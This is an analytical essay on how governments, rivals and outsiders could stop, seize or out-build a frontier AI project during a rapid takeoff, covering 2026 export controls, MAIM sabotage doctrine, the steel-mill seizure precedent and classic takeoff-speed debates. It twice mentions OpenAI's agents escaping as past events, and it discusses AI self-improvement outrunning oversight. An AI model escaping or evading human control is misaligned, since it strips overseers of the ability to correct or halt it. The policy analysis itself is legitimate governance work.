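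The government employed people at CAISI who could have advised on both points, but they seem to have had little influence. The June executive order partly repeats this pattern. CSIS notes that it put the Treasury in charge of a new office to coordinate software repairs and gave the cyber agencies, which have most of the technical knowledge, a consulting role. Wiles was given a role in deciding which models the scheme covers.

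Still, the June episode suggests how an outsider without expertise could save time. The Commerce Department imposed its restriction first, and the detailed technical work took place over the next eighteen days. In the response-time test, judging comes before deciding, but a government can do most of the judging afterwards if its order is reversible. Acting this way leads to a higher rate of false alarms. In this case users lost a product for less than three weeks, which is a small harm compared with a real chance of catastrophe but a large one if it happens every month.

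Repeated false alarms would also make later orders less effective. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictable policy confuses markets and weakens the cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis. Companies that expect arbitrary treatment might also tell officials less about their unreleased models, and the government gets much of its information from these companies.

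### Whether anyone can stop training

All of these orders concerned the use of finished models. Anthropic could keep training Fable's successors throughout June, and Chatham House points out that restrictions just before release do not slow frontier development. The orders therefore leave a serious gap in the case that matters most for takeoff speed, in which a company uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Taking a released model away from customers would also free some chips for that research.

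The June letter affected the company's internal work in one respect, by barring foreign employees from using the two models. A similar letter about an unreleased model could remove a large part of a company's research staff from the project, but the American staff could continue, along with any AI agents they were running.

Hegseth's declaration in February came closer to giving the government control over training. Amazon and Google, both major Pentagon contractors, supply Anthropic's computing power. If they had stopped all business with Anthropic, it would have lost the chips it trains on. Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that the procurement laws do not allow the government to require such a broad cutoff. Congress passed a law to impose comparable limits on the Chinese firm Huawei.

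Other powers look just as uncertain. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but to make Anthropic cooperate rather than stop. A president could try emergency economic powers, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the power to regulate imports under such a law did not include the power to impose tariffs. Three justices wrote that Congress must clearly authorise powers of great importance, even in emergency laws. The June executive order does not help either, because it explicitly creates no licensing requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

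Congress could pass a law to stop such projects. The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would, as its name indicates, prohibit superintelligence, but it gives officials no power unless it is enacted. Any such ban has to define what it forbids in terms that inspectors can check before anyone builds it. A limit on training compute can be checked in advance, but it would block some harmless models and miss a dangerous one that needs less compute. A limit on abilities is closer to the concern, but a company may not discover that it has crossed the limit until it tests the finished model.

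A legally doubtful order might still last long enough to matter. Judge Lin took 27 days to block the Pentagon's designation, and the appeals court never paused the exclusion under the 2018 act. During a two-month takeoff, a president who ordered a halt without clear authority could control the project for a critical month before a judge intervened. The same delay would also protect a president who ordered a halt for bad reasons.

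A project can be halted quickly. OpenAI stopped its own training in September without destroying anything, and restarted within two weeks. Verifying a halt is harder, because outsiders cannot see what a data centre's chips are doing. A government would need people inside who could read the records.

### States with no jurisdiction over the project

Most governments have no legal authority over any frontier developer, and events in June showed that they also had little control over the AI they used. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, then lost that access within days because of the Commerce Department's letter. The letter also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, although Britain's had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. On 5 June the White House had instructed American security agencies to make sure that no company could switch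 off an AI system the agencies relied on. Just Security observes that a week later the White House made Anthropic switch off systems that allied governments relied on.

A foreign government can bargain with Washington or with the company, and a few countries could withhold equipment that chip factories need. Withholding it works slowly, because chips already installed in a data centre keep running. If takeoff takes months, sabotage may be the only remaining option that could work in time.

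Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger all of them. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to disable a project before it succeeds. If every major power knows that the others would do this, none should expect to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

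The threatened actions escalate from spying to covert disruption of training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies and, as a last resort, to bombing them. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make these steps clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities, and allow some form of inspection. Inspection would remove a state's reason to attack by letting it see that its rival is not racing ahead.

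An advantage of the proposal for outsiders is that a saboteur does not need legal authority, the developer's consent or the ability to build a model. Large data centres are also easy to find and hard to protect. A credible threat might persuade the leading state to accept limits without any attack. It is hard to know beforehand whether the proposal would work in time.

Above all, the rival has to recognise when ordinary AI development has turned into a bid for superintelligence. There is no moment as clear as a nuclear missile strike, the unmistakable event on which nuclear deterrence rests. The decisive change could be an unreleased model that speeds up the company's own research. A state with agents or hacked accounts inside the company might learn of it, and would see more than any satellite could. But Stalin had excellent spies in the atomic project and still did not act on their reports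 for years.

Overestimating a rival's progress is as dangerous as underestimating it. When the Americans overestimated the German bomb programme, the mistake did little harm because the countries were already at war. A state that made the same mistake in peacetime and bombed a data centre could start a war over a project that was years from success.

The threat may also be hard to believe. If the project belongs to a nuclear power, a rival has to convince that country's government that it would risk nuclear war to stop a training run. Covert disruption carries less risk, but the victim may repair the damage in days and may not realise it was meant as a warning. Defenders of the proposal can reply that uncertain threats still deter, since a government can fear retaliation without being sure of it. That reply is stronger for a deliberate national programme than for a company that drifts into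 rapid self-improvement without its government's knowledge.

Even a successful attack would mainly delay a project, since the staff's knowledge and probably some copies of the weights would survive. If compute is the bottleneck, destroying the largest data centres could set the project back by many months, but if progress comes mostly from better software, the smaller number of machines that survive might be enough to continue. States that take the threat of attack seriously will also disperse, hide or fortify their data centres, which makes inspection harder.

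How quickly a state could sabotage a project depends on the method. It can launch missiles in minutes, but gaining secret access to a well-guarded network takes long preparation, and leaders would want to be confident before using either. A state could carry out an attack faster by preparing in advance. It would find it harder to shorten the time it needs to notice and judge the threat, and a foreign government is weakest at those stages.

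### Elapsed times

No foreign state is known to have tried any of this against a frontier developer, so the measured times all come from American actions. The starting points differ, so the second column gives the event from which each time to a decision is counted.

| Action | Clock starts | Time to decision | Time to take effect | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to bank chiefs | Mythos announced, 7 April | Same day | Same day | No |
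| Executive order on voluntary testing | Mythos announced, 7 April | 56 days | Up to 60 days for the new tests | Not on companies |
| White House accord | Mythos announced, 7 April | 175 days | 93 days to the first deadlines | No |
| Export-control letter | Fable 5 released, 9 June | 3 days | Hours | Yes |
| End of the export controls | Letter received, 12 June | 18 days | 1 day | Yes |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Officials preview the model, date unknown | Unknown, but before release | At release | No |
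| Supply-chain-risk designation | Hegseth meets Amodei, 24 February | 3 days | About 7 months for classified work | Yes, partly struck down |
| First court order against the designation | Designation announced, 27 February | 27 days | Pending final ruling | Yes |
| Appeals ruling for the Pentagon | Designation announced, 27 February | 210 days | Exclusion already in force | Yes, rehearing requested |
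| Ban Superintelligence Act | Not yet law | – | – | No |

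## Taking over a project or building a rival

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took three days to cut off users' access to Fable 5. Taking ownership of the model and having better ones built under government direction would have taken much longer. A frontier developer depends on chips, the electricity to run them, data, unpublished know-how, and people who know how to train the next model. A government can stop a project by removing any one of these, but it needs all of them at once to take over a project or build a rival.

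Someone who gains legal title to an AI company gets its weights, contracts and offices. An engineer could copy the weights within hours, and the new owner could run them elsewhere, but they would soon be out of date because competitors use more computing power to train better models. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The new owner also needs the chip rental companies to keep supplying the project and the employees, who can resign, to stay.

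Much of the unpublished know-how is in those employees' heads. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. He thought that within a few years, the American companies' lead in algorithms could be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. If he is right, a newcomer with the same chips but only published methods would train a much weaker model.

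### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast of a government takeover is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily.

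He did not think the government had to own the companies or employ the researchers. It might deal with them as the Defense Department deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud providers. He pointed to Covid as an example of how fast the change could come. In late February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected the response to AI to be equally late, crude and large.

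His main reasons were that no private company could protect its weights from Chinese spies, that a chief executive should not command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competing companies would not slow down at dangerous moments. He was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he claimed that officials would find the alternative unacceptable once they understood it.

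In late 2026 the first half of this forecast looks right, since Mythos and the escapes of OpenAI's agents were the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind, but the second half has not happened. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump said in an interview on 28 September, eight days after the second escape of OpenAI's agents, that he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still one to two years away. But his looser version, in which defence contracts would count as "The Project", is so broad that it would be hard to prove wrong.

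Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Progress since then has weakened that objection. A stronger one is that governments may not take control of AI even if it advances that quickly. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep only the final, military steps secret. They could do the same with AI if a model is only an ingredient that becomes a weapon when someone adds secret plans and equipment. If a stolen model could design weapons and better models by itself, the comparison with the atomic bomb would fit better, and a government project would be more plausible.

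*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a different criticism, that the forecast helps to cause what it describes, because officials who read that a race for national survival is inevitable may start one. Levin and Maas similarly warn that a government may begin a sprint because it assumes its rivals will. Since the race depends partly on what officials believe, leaders still have a choice about whether to start it.

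### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation means that a government gradually gains control of private AI companies through rules, contracts and pressure, without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this is the more likely path in the United States and has already begun. The government first learns what companies are doing through reports and tests. It then sets conditions on what they release and to whom. Later it brings them into classified work and claims priority on their computing capacity. It would seize a company only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

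A government would probably move in gradual steps, mainly because a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. A seizure would also disrupt the cloud contracts, energy deals and sales to businesses that the companies depend on. The American arms industry already combines private ownership with close state control.

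The events of 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's. CAISI tests models before release. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and the request to limit GPT-5.6 imposed conditions, although officials improvised both. There are also signs of the later steps. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

The government has also considered taking stakes in AI companies. In June, Trump spoke of making them a "partnership" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly suggested that the leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). When asked in the September interview why the government did not take shares, as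 it had in the chipmaker Intel, Trump replied, "I might." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. A 5% share of OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion, but it would not let the government direct research.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all of this, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of each large AI company, because he thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. By contrast, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders favour full public ownership if investors lose faith, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). A government would probably find a failing company easier to take over, since its staff and shareholders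 would have fewer alternatives. But that opportunity would come when the company ran out of money, which may not be when the technology becomes dangerous.

As a forecast, the case for soft nationalisation rests on two weak assumptions. The first is that officials have years to escalate. President Biden's reporting order dates from October 2023, and three years later the government still has no established power over training. The second is that legal and commercial obstacles will matter as much as they do now. A president who believed a company was weeks from superintelligence would care much less about compensating its shareholders. The Cairo Review itself lists developments that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a big advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough.

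China's government has more power over its companies, but The Cairo Review expects it to steer them rather than take them over. A nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

### What happened when Truman seized the steel mills

On the evening of 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to shut down the American steel industry. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills, and the order took effect at midnight. Sawyer left the companies' presidents in charge as government managers, and the steelworkers stayed at work.

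The companies went to court at once. A federal judge ruled against the government on 29 April, 21 days after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the next day. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither Congress nor the constitution had given Truman the authority to take the mills. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power and decided against it. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

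A president could therefore nominally take over an AI company within a day and might hold it for about two months, which is as long as the shortest takeoff considered so far. If a law authorized the seizure, the government could hold the company for longer. Redirecting the company's work would be harder. Truman wanted the mills to keep making the same steel with the same people in charge, but a government that seized an AI company would probably want to change what it was doing, and would need employees who had joined a private company to accept the change.

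### What staff departures would do to a seized laboratory

Legal control of an AI company is of little use without the staff's support, as events at OpenAI showed. On 17 November 2023, its board used its full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

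A seizure might provoke a similar revolt. If many researchers left, customers would notice little at first, because a finished model runs without the people who trained it, but work on the next model would suffer. Large training runs break down in ways that only experienced people can diagnose quickly, and new staff would repeat experiments that their predecessors knew had failed. AI agents could do some of this work. The more research they do, the less a government depends on the researchers, though it still needs someone who can judge whether the agents' work is sound.

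The security measures that justify a takeover would also drive people away. Aschenbrenner expected constant monitoring, extreme vetting, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Many of the best researchers are not American citizens, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. The June letter, an early and smaller example of such measures, barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own models.

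A government could reduce the losses by leaving the researchers with their employer and giving the company a contract, which would also avoid the federal pay limits. It could also make it harder for researchers who resigned to continue their work elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act, read literally, would let a president control the supply of computing power so tightly that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Researchers who left would then have nowhere in the country to do the same work. Lawyers dispute whether a president could impose such controls without Congress or the courts.

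### What a centralised project would need

Money is probably the easiest requirement, since OpenAI's compute budget alone is already at least half the yearly cost of a new Manhattan Project. Security is harder. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, a government that merged these laboratories would bring the spies into its own project.

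The project would also need ways to halt its work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts that could block the training of a new model, danger thresholds that trigger a halt, and a separate team to estimate the risk. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, as well as after each large increase in compute and whenever a model showed a listed ability. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, American agencies' system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A head of government without technical knowledge would benefit greatly from such a system, but Congress would have to give the board its powers, which takes months.

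MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a national project would be unacceptably dangerous even if well managed. The project would have to stay ahead of China without starting a war, keep control of its own AI, and avoid giving a few people the means to seize power. Barnett and Scher would prefer that governments prepare a joint halt.

### How long each input takes

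An outsider who cannot take over the leading project can try to build a rival. The outsider can work on all the inputs at the same time, so how long this takes depends on the slowest input.

*Chips.* In 2023 buyers of Nvidia's H100 waited up to eleven months, but by early 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four. A rich buyer can shorten the wait by paying in advance or outbidding others for rented chips, though mostly by making other buyers wait longer. A buyer in a country that the US government distrusts also needs an export licence, which money cannot replace.

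*Buildings.* Ordinary construction takes one to two years. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that operators in China can build 100 megawatts of capacity in 12 months. Musk's company xAI had its Colossus 1 data centre running after 122 days by moving into a disused factory in Memphis. Money makes the most difference here because it pays for round-the-clock work and existing buildings.

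Electricity can take the longest to secure. In 2024 the main utility in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that big new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. Colossus 1 got around the problem with gas turbines on trailers, but turbine manufacturers now have orders for years ahead, so a newcomer cannot count on doing the same.

A large enough offer can bring in a few star researchers within weeks. Hiring a full team takes longer, partly because some researchers' contracts delay a move to a competitor, and higher pay doesn't increase the number of people who have trained a frontier model.

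*Data and know-how.* Contractors can supply specialist data within months, but feedback from millions of users comes only after a company has a product that people want. Other know-how comes from staff who already have it or from the builder's own failures.

Training adds to the construction time. xAI released Grok 3, the first model it trained on Colossus 1, about five and a half months after the site reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. A builder who had staff, power and chips ready and matched xAI's times for both construction and training could finish in about ten months. If construction took two years instead, the total would be about thirty months.

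### Newcomers since 2023

Barnett and Scher's list of open research questions includes how long a new actor needs to build a data centre or reach a given level of AI. There are only a few cases to learn from, and most of the builders in them had large advantages over an ordinary outsider.

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. He already had AI experience from co-founding OpenAI in 2015 and running Tesla, which trains its own AI for cars, and he recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By February 2025, 23 months later, xAI's Grok 3 came close to the best models of the time. That is close to the 24 months assumed for a rival in the hypothetical case at the start.

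Since then xAI has stayed close without taking a lasting lead. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at the top of one index of tool use and multi-step tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). On 10 November, 44 months after xAI's founding, Musk said that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but that Grok 5 could overtake it within months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). Musk has reason to praise his own product, so his admission is more credible than his prediction. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor, as the user of Colossus 1, the data centre that Musk built to catch up.

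Meta already had chips, data and its own Llama models, but had fallen behind. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It then offered researchers at other companies pay packages, some reportedly worth more than $100 million. At least two recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the Scale AI deal. It was a large improvement on Llama, though Meta acknowledged it was still weaker at programming and at long unsupervised tasks. Rebuilding a team therefore takes about ten months when everything else is in place.

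DeepSeek is the most encouraging case for an outsider with less money. Liang Wenfeng ran High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US restricted their export in 2022. He founded DeepSeek in July 2023, and in January 2025 its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. But Liang had spent years assembling the chips and engineers, so someone who started with only his fortune in 2023 would have taken longer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips then delayed the training of DeepSeek's next generation of models.

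The United Arab Emirates has enormous wealth and cheap energy, and appointed a minister for AI in 2017. In September 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, after training it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The model was clearly weaker than GPT-4, released six months earlier. In May 2025 the country agreed to host a huge data centre campus with OpenAI and other American companies, but the US government did not approve a large shipment of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42 until November. More than three years after Falcon 180B, the country has an important share of the industry's infrastructure but no frontier model of its own.

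| Builder | Start | First model near the frontier | Months | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 | Behind Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026, by Musk's account |
| Meta's new laboratory | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 | Programming and long unsupervised tasks |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 | About four months at the time |
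| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B, September 2023 | None | – | No frontier model by December 2026 |

These cases probably make building a rival look easier than it is, because people remember the newcomers that came close. Frontier training runs have also become more expensive since 2023. The three companies that got near the frontier did so while the leaders were improving slowly enough to allow it, and it is much less certain that a follower could do the same during a takeoff.

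### The limit that chips set

China is the outsider best placed to build without American help. Its government can order land cleared, and electricity is its great advantage in AI (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that power and industrial mobilisation, rather than chips, would limit the largest training clusters, and that China might outbuild the United States.

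Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated from satellite images and public documents that it had about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that builders began clearing land for the site in October 2023 and that the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. By August 2026 three buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, at a cost of about $6.4 billion. Each building has taken about two years from the start of work on its shell to nearly full operation. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

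Huawei struggles to make enough good chips because American export controls keep the most advanced manufacturing equipment out of China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. The tightest limit on Huawei now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, the lower performance of each Huawei chip will account for more of the gap in computing power.

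Spending more does little to shorten this delay, but a change in American policy could end it quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Other countries have no real alternative to American chips. Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds what it can make (Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

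The comparison exaggerates China's weakness in one respect. Chinese companies have trained models that trail American ones by months, with a small fraction of the compute. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, attributes this to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in neighbouring countries, and training on American models' answers. In November 2026 the US government and American companies moved against all three, and Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. If he is right, part of China's speed depended on access to American chips and models that the United States could withdraw.

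### Cheaper routes

Few outsiders could afford a rival on this scale. At Horinger's cost per chip equivalent, matching the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would take about $95 billion, although Nvidia's chips would probably be cheaper for the same performance. An outsider could get part of what a rival would provide for less money.

An outsider can buy a stake within weeks if the company wants the money, but even a huge offer may fail if it doesn't. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and the board rejected the offer four days later. A minority stake rarely gives an outsider the power to change a project's course, but it does provide information and perhaps a chance to talk to the chief executive, which could shorten the time the outsider needs to notice and judge the project.

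Hiring a whole team is faster than recruiting its members one at a time, and the team already knows how to work together. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a company with about 70 employees, and paid Inflection roughly $650 million, mainly to license its technology. In August 2025, 17 months later, Microsoft presented the first large model the new group had trained entirely in-house, and it ranked well below the leading models. An agreement with OpenAI had limited how large a model Microsoft could train, so the team might have done better elsewhere. A billionaire could also hire a whole team but would have to supply the chips, which Microsoft already had.

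A state can also steal a model. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal an AI able to do research and use it to start its own rapid improvement, without having to train one. A state that did this would still need enough chips to run many copies and the know-how to improve on the stolen version.

Open-weight models are the quickest legal route. An outsider with suitable computers can have one running within a day, study it, adapt it and keep it even if the developer later changes its mind. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking Chinese releases. A model half a year behind the best may be good enough for a government that mainly wants to defend its networks or stop depending on a foreign company. But having an open-weight model gives the government no influence over the leading project, and the next open-weight model will be available only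 if its developer publishes it.

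## Arguments for fast and for slow takeoff

Once AI does most of the research, whether a rival or a government could still keep up with the leading companies depends on takeoff speed. The best-known arguments about takeoff speed date from 2008 to 2021, so parts of them can already be checked against events up to 2026.

### Effort and resistance

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom describes the speed of takeoff with one relation:

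*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The higher the recalcitrance, the less a given effort achieves. Bostrom gave no units for either, so this relation can be used to organise an argument but not to predict a date.

He expected effort to surge for two reasons. An AI at roughly human level would attract money and researchers. Later it would reach what he calls crossover, the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. After that, each gain in ability would also add to the effort, so the next gain would come sooner.

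Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, puts this into mathematical form. If I is the system's intelligence, the total effort is αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of its human researchers. With a constant recalcitrance k,

*dI/dt = (αI + β) / k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and intelligence grows only in a straight line. If recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential and each doubling eventually takes less time than the one before. All three cases involve an AI that improves itself, so self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion.

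Bostrom thought AI would probably be easy to improve around human level (he called this low "recalcitrance"). He reasoned that one last insight might arrive when everything else was ready, that an AI that had learned to read could absorb the internet, and that a project could buy far more hardware. Grace doubted that such easy gains would still be available, because developers would have used them on the way to human level. She was largely right about text and hardware, since companies trained models on enormous amounts of text and filled data centres with chips while the models were still well below human level at most work.

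She also thought the argument that more effort leads to runaway growth was weak. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its work, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to matter. A strong loop is more likely at an AI company, because its product can write code and run experiments, which is much of what its staff do, but the loop stays weak until AI does most of the company's work.

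More effort may also produce less progress than Bostrom assumed. Grace looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and progress. This was a single example, and she did not investigate it further.

Benthall argues that recalcitrance must eventually be very high, at least for prediction, which any intelligent system needs. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. Its calculations can at best be perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. It cannot improve its starting assumptions by calculation alone, and it has to get new data from the outside world. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion driven purely by software is very unlikely.

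This shows that limits exist, but not that they are close to human ability. A system could far surpass the best human researchers and still be far from a perfect calculation. Benthall is more persuasive about hardware and data. If an AI needs new chips or slow experiments to improve, it has to wait for them, which gives a government a chance to notice and block the orders.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

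Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about takeoff speed in late 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and some later essays. "Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself until it is far more capable than anything else.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and its gross anatomy is similar to a chimpanzee's. Yet only humans developed science. Evolution cannot plan, so a fairly small set of changes must have produced this enormous gain in ability. He inferred that AI designers, or an AI redesigning itself, could come across a similar set. He also saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second.

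A sudden gain in resources could also set off a jump. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already planned. Suppose it then hacked or rented 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it worked only ten times as fast as a result, the planned improvements would take five years, and each later improvement would benefit from the larger hardware too. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can start a chain reaction without any change to the pile's design.

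He expected the largest jump when an AI could do AI research as well as people do. Technology was already advancing exponentially or faster while human brains stayed the same. If each discovery also improved the researcher, he argued, the doubling time of progress would keep shrinking rather than drop only once.

The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks because it is a single case. It shows that some paths of design include a large jump in ability, but it doesn't show that AI developers will take one of those paths. Yudkowsky also refused to give a formula for the speed because he thought unpredictable jumps and bottlenecks would make any calculation worthless. His argument therefore supports a wide range of durations. He often spoke of weeks or less, but said that a foom lasting two years would fit his argument just as well.

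Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The Manhattan Project is evidence for both views, since its managers kept it secret from Senator Truman but Stalin's spies found out about it. A two-year takeoff therefore gives a government enough time to act only if it learns of the project early.

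### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson instead attributed human success mainly to culture, above all language, which let people collect and pass on what they learned. He argued that culture brings little benefit until it has enough support, so it can take off suddenly without a revolutionary brain design. If he is right, the human example suggests that groups that share knowledge have an advantage over a single brilliant mind.

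Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was many years ahead on a very important technology, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools did little to improve the people using them, a problem that an AI rewriting its own code would not have.

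Hanson also questioned the scale of the claim, estimating that an AI would have to increase its capacity by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from insignificance to world domination. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it only about a million times more effective. Yudkowsky rejected this description. He expected "some number of years" of development before a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI could build advanced nanotechnology. His version is less extreme than the one Hanson attacked, and those first years would give outsiders some chance to notice.

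Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most about whether improvements would stay with the project that made them. Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard for AI systems with different designs to exchange what they had learned, so the leading project would keep its gains. Hanson expected AI to develop like other technologies, which start in many different forms and then settle on common standards. Developers would then copy one another and trade components.

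Even so, historical trends led Hanson to watch for a transition, lasting several years, to world growth 100 to 1,000 times faster than today's.

### Christiano's weaker version first

Christiano argued in 2018 that people usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, because the worse version is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. A weaker AI should therefore make the world economy grow by something like 50% a year before a stronger one can make it grow by 100%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years rather than months or decades.

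He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. A weaker AI would also improve itself, but more slowly, so the feedback loop would build gradually. He did not think the comparison with chimpanzees refuted this, because evolution had never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

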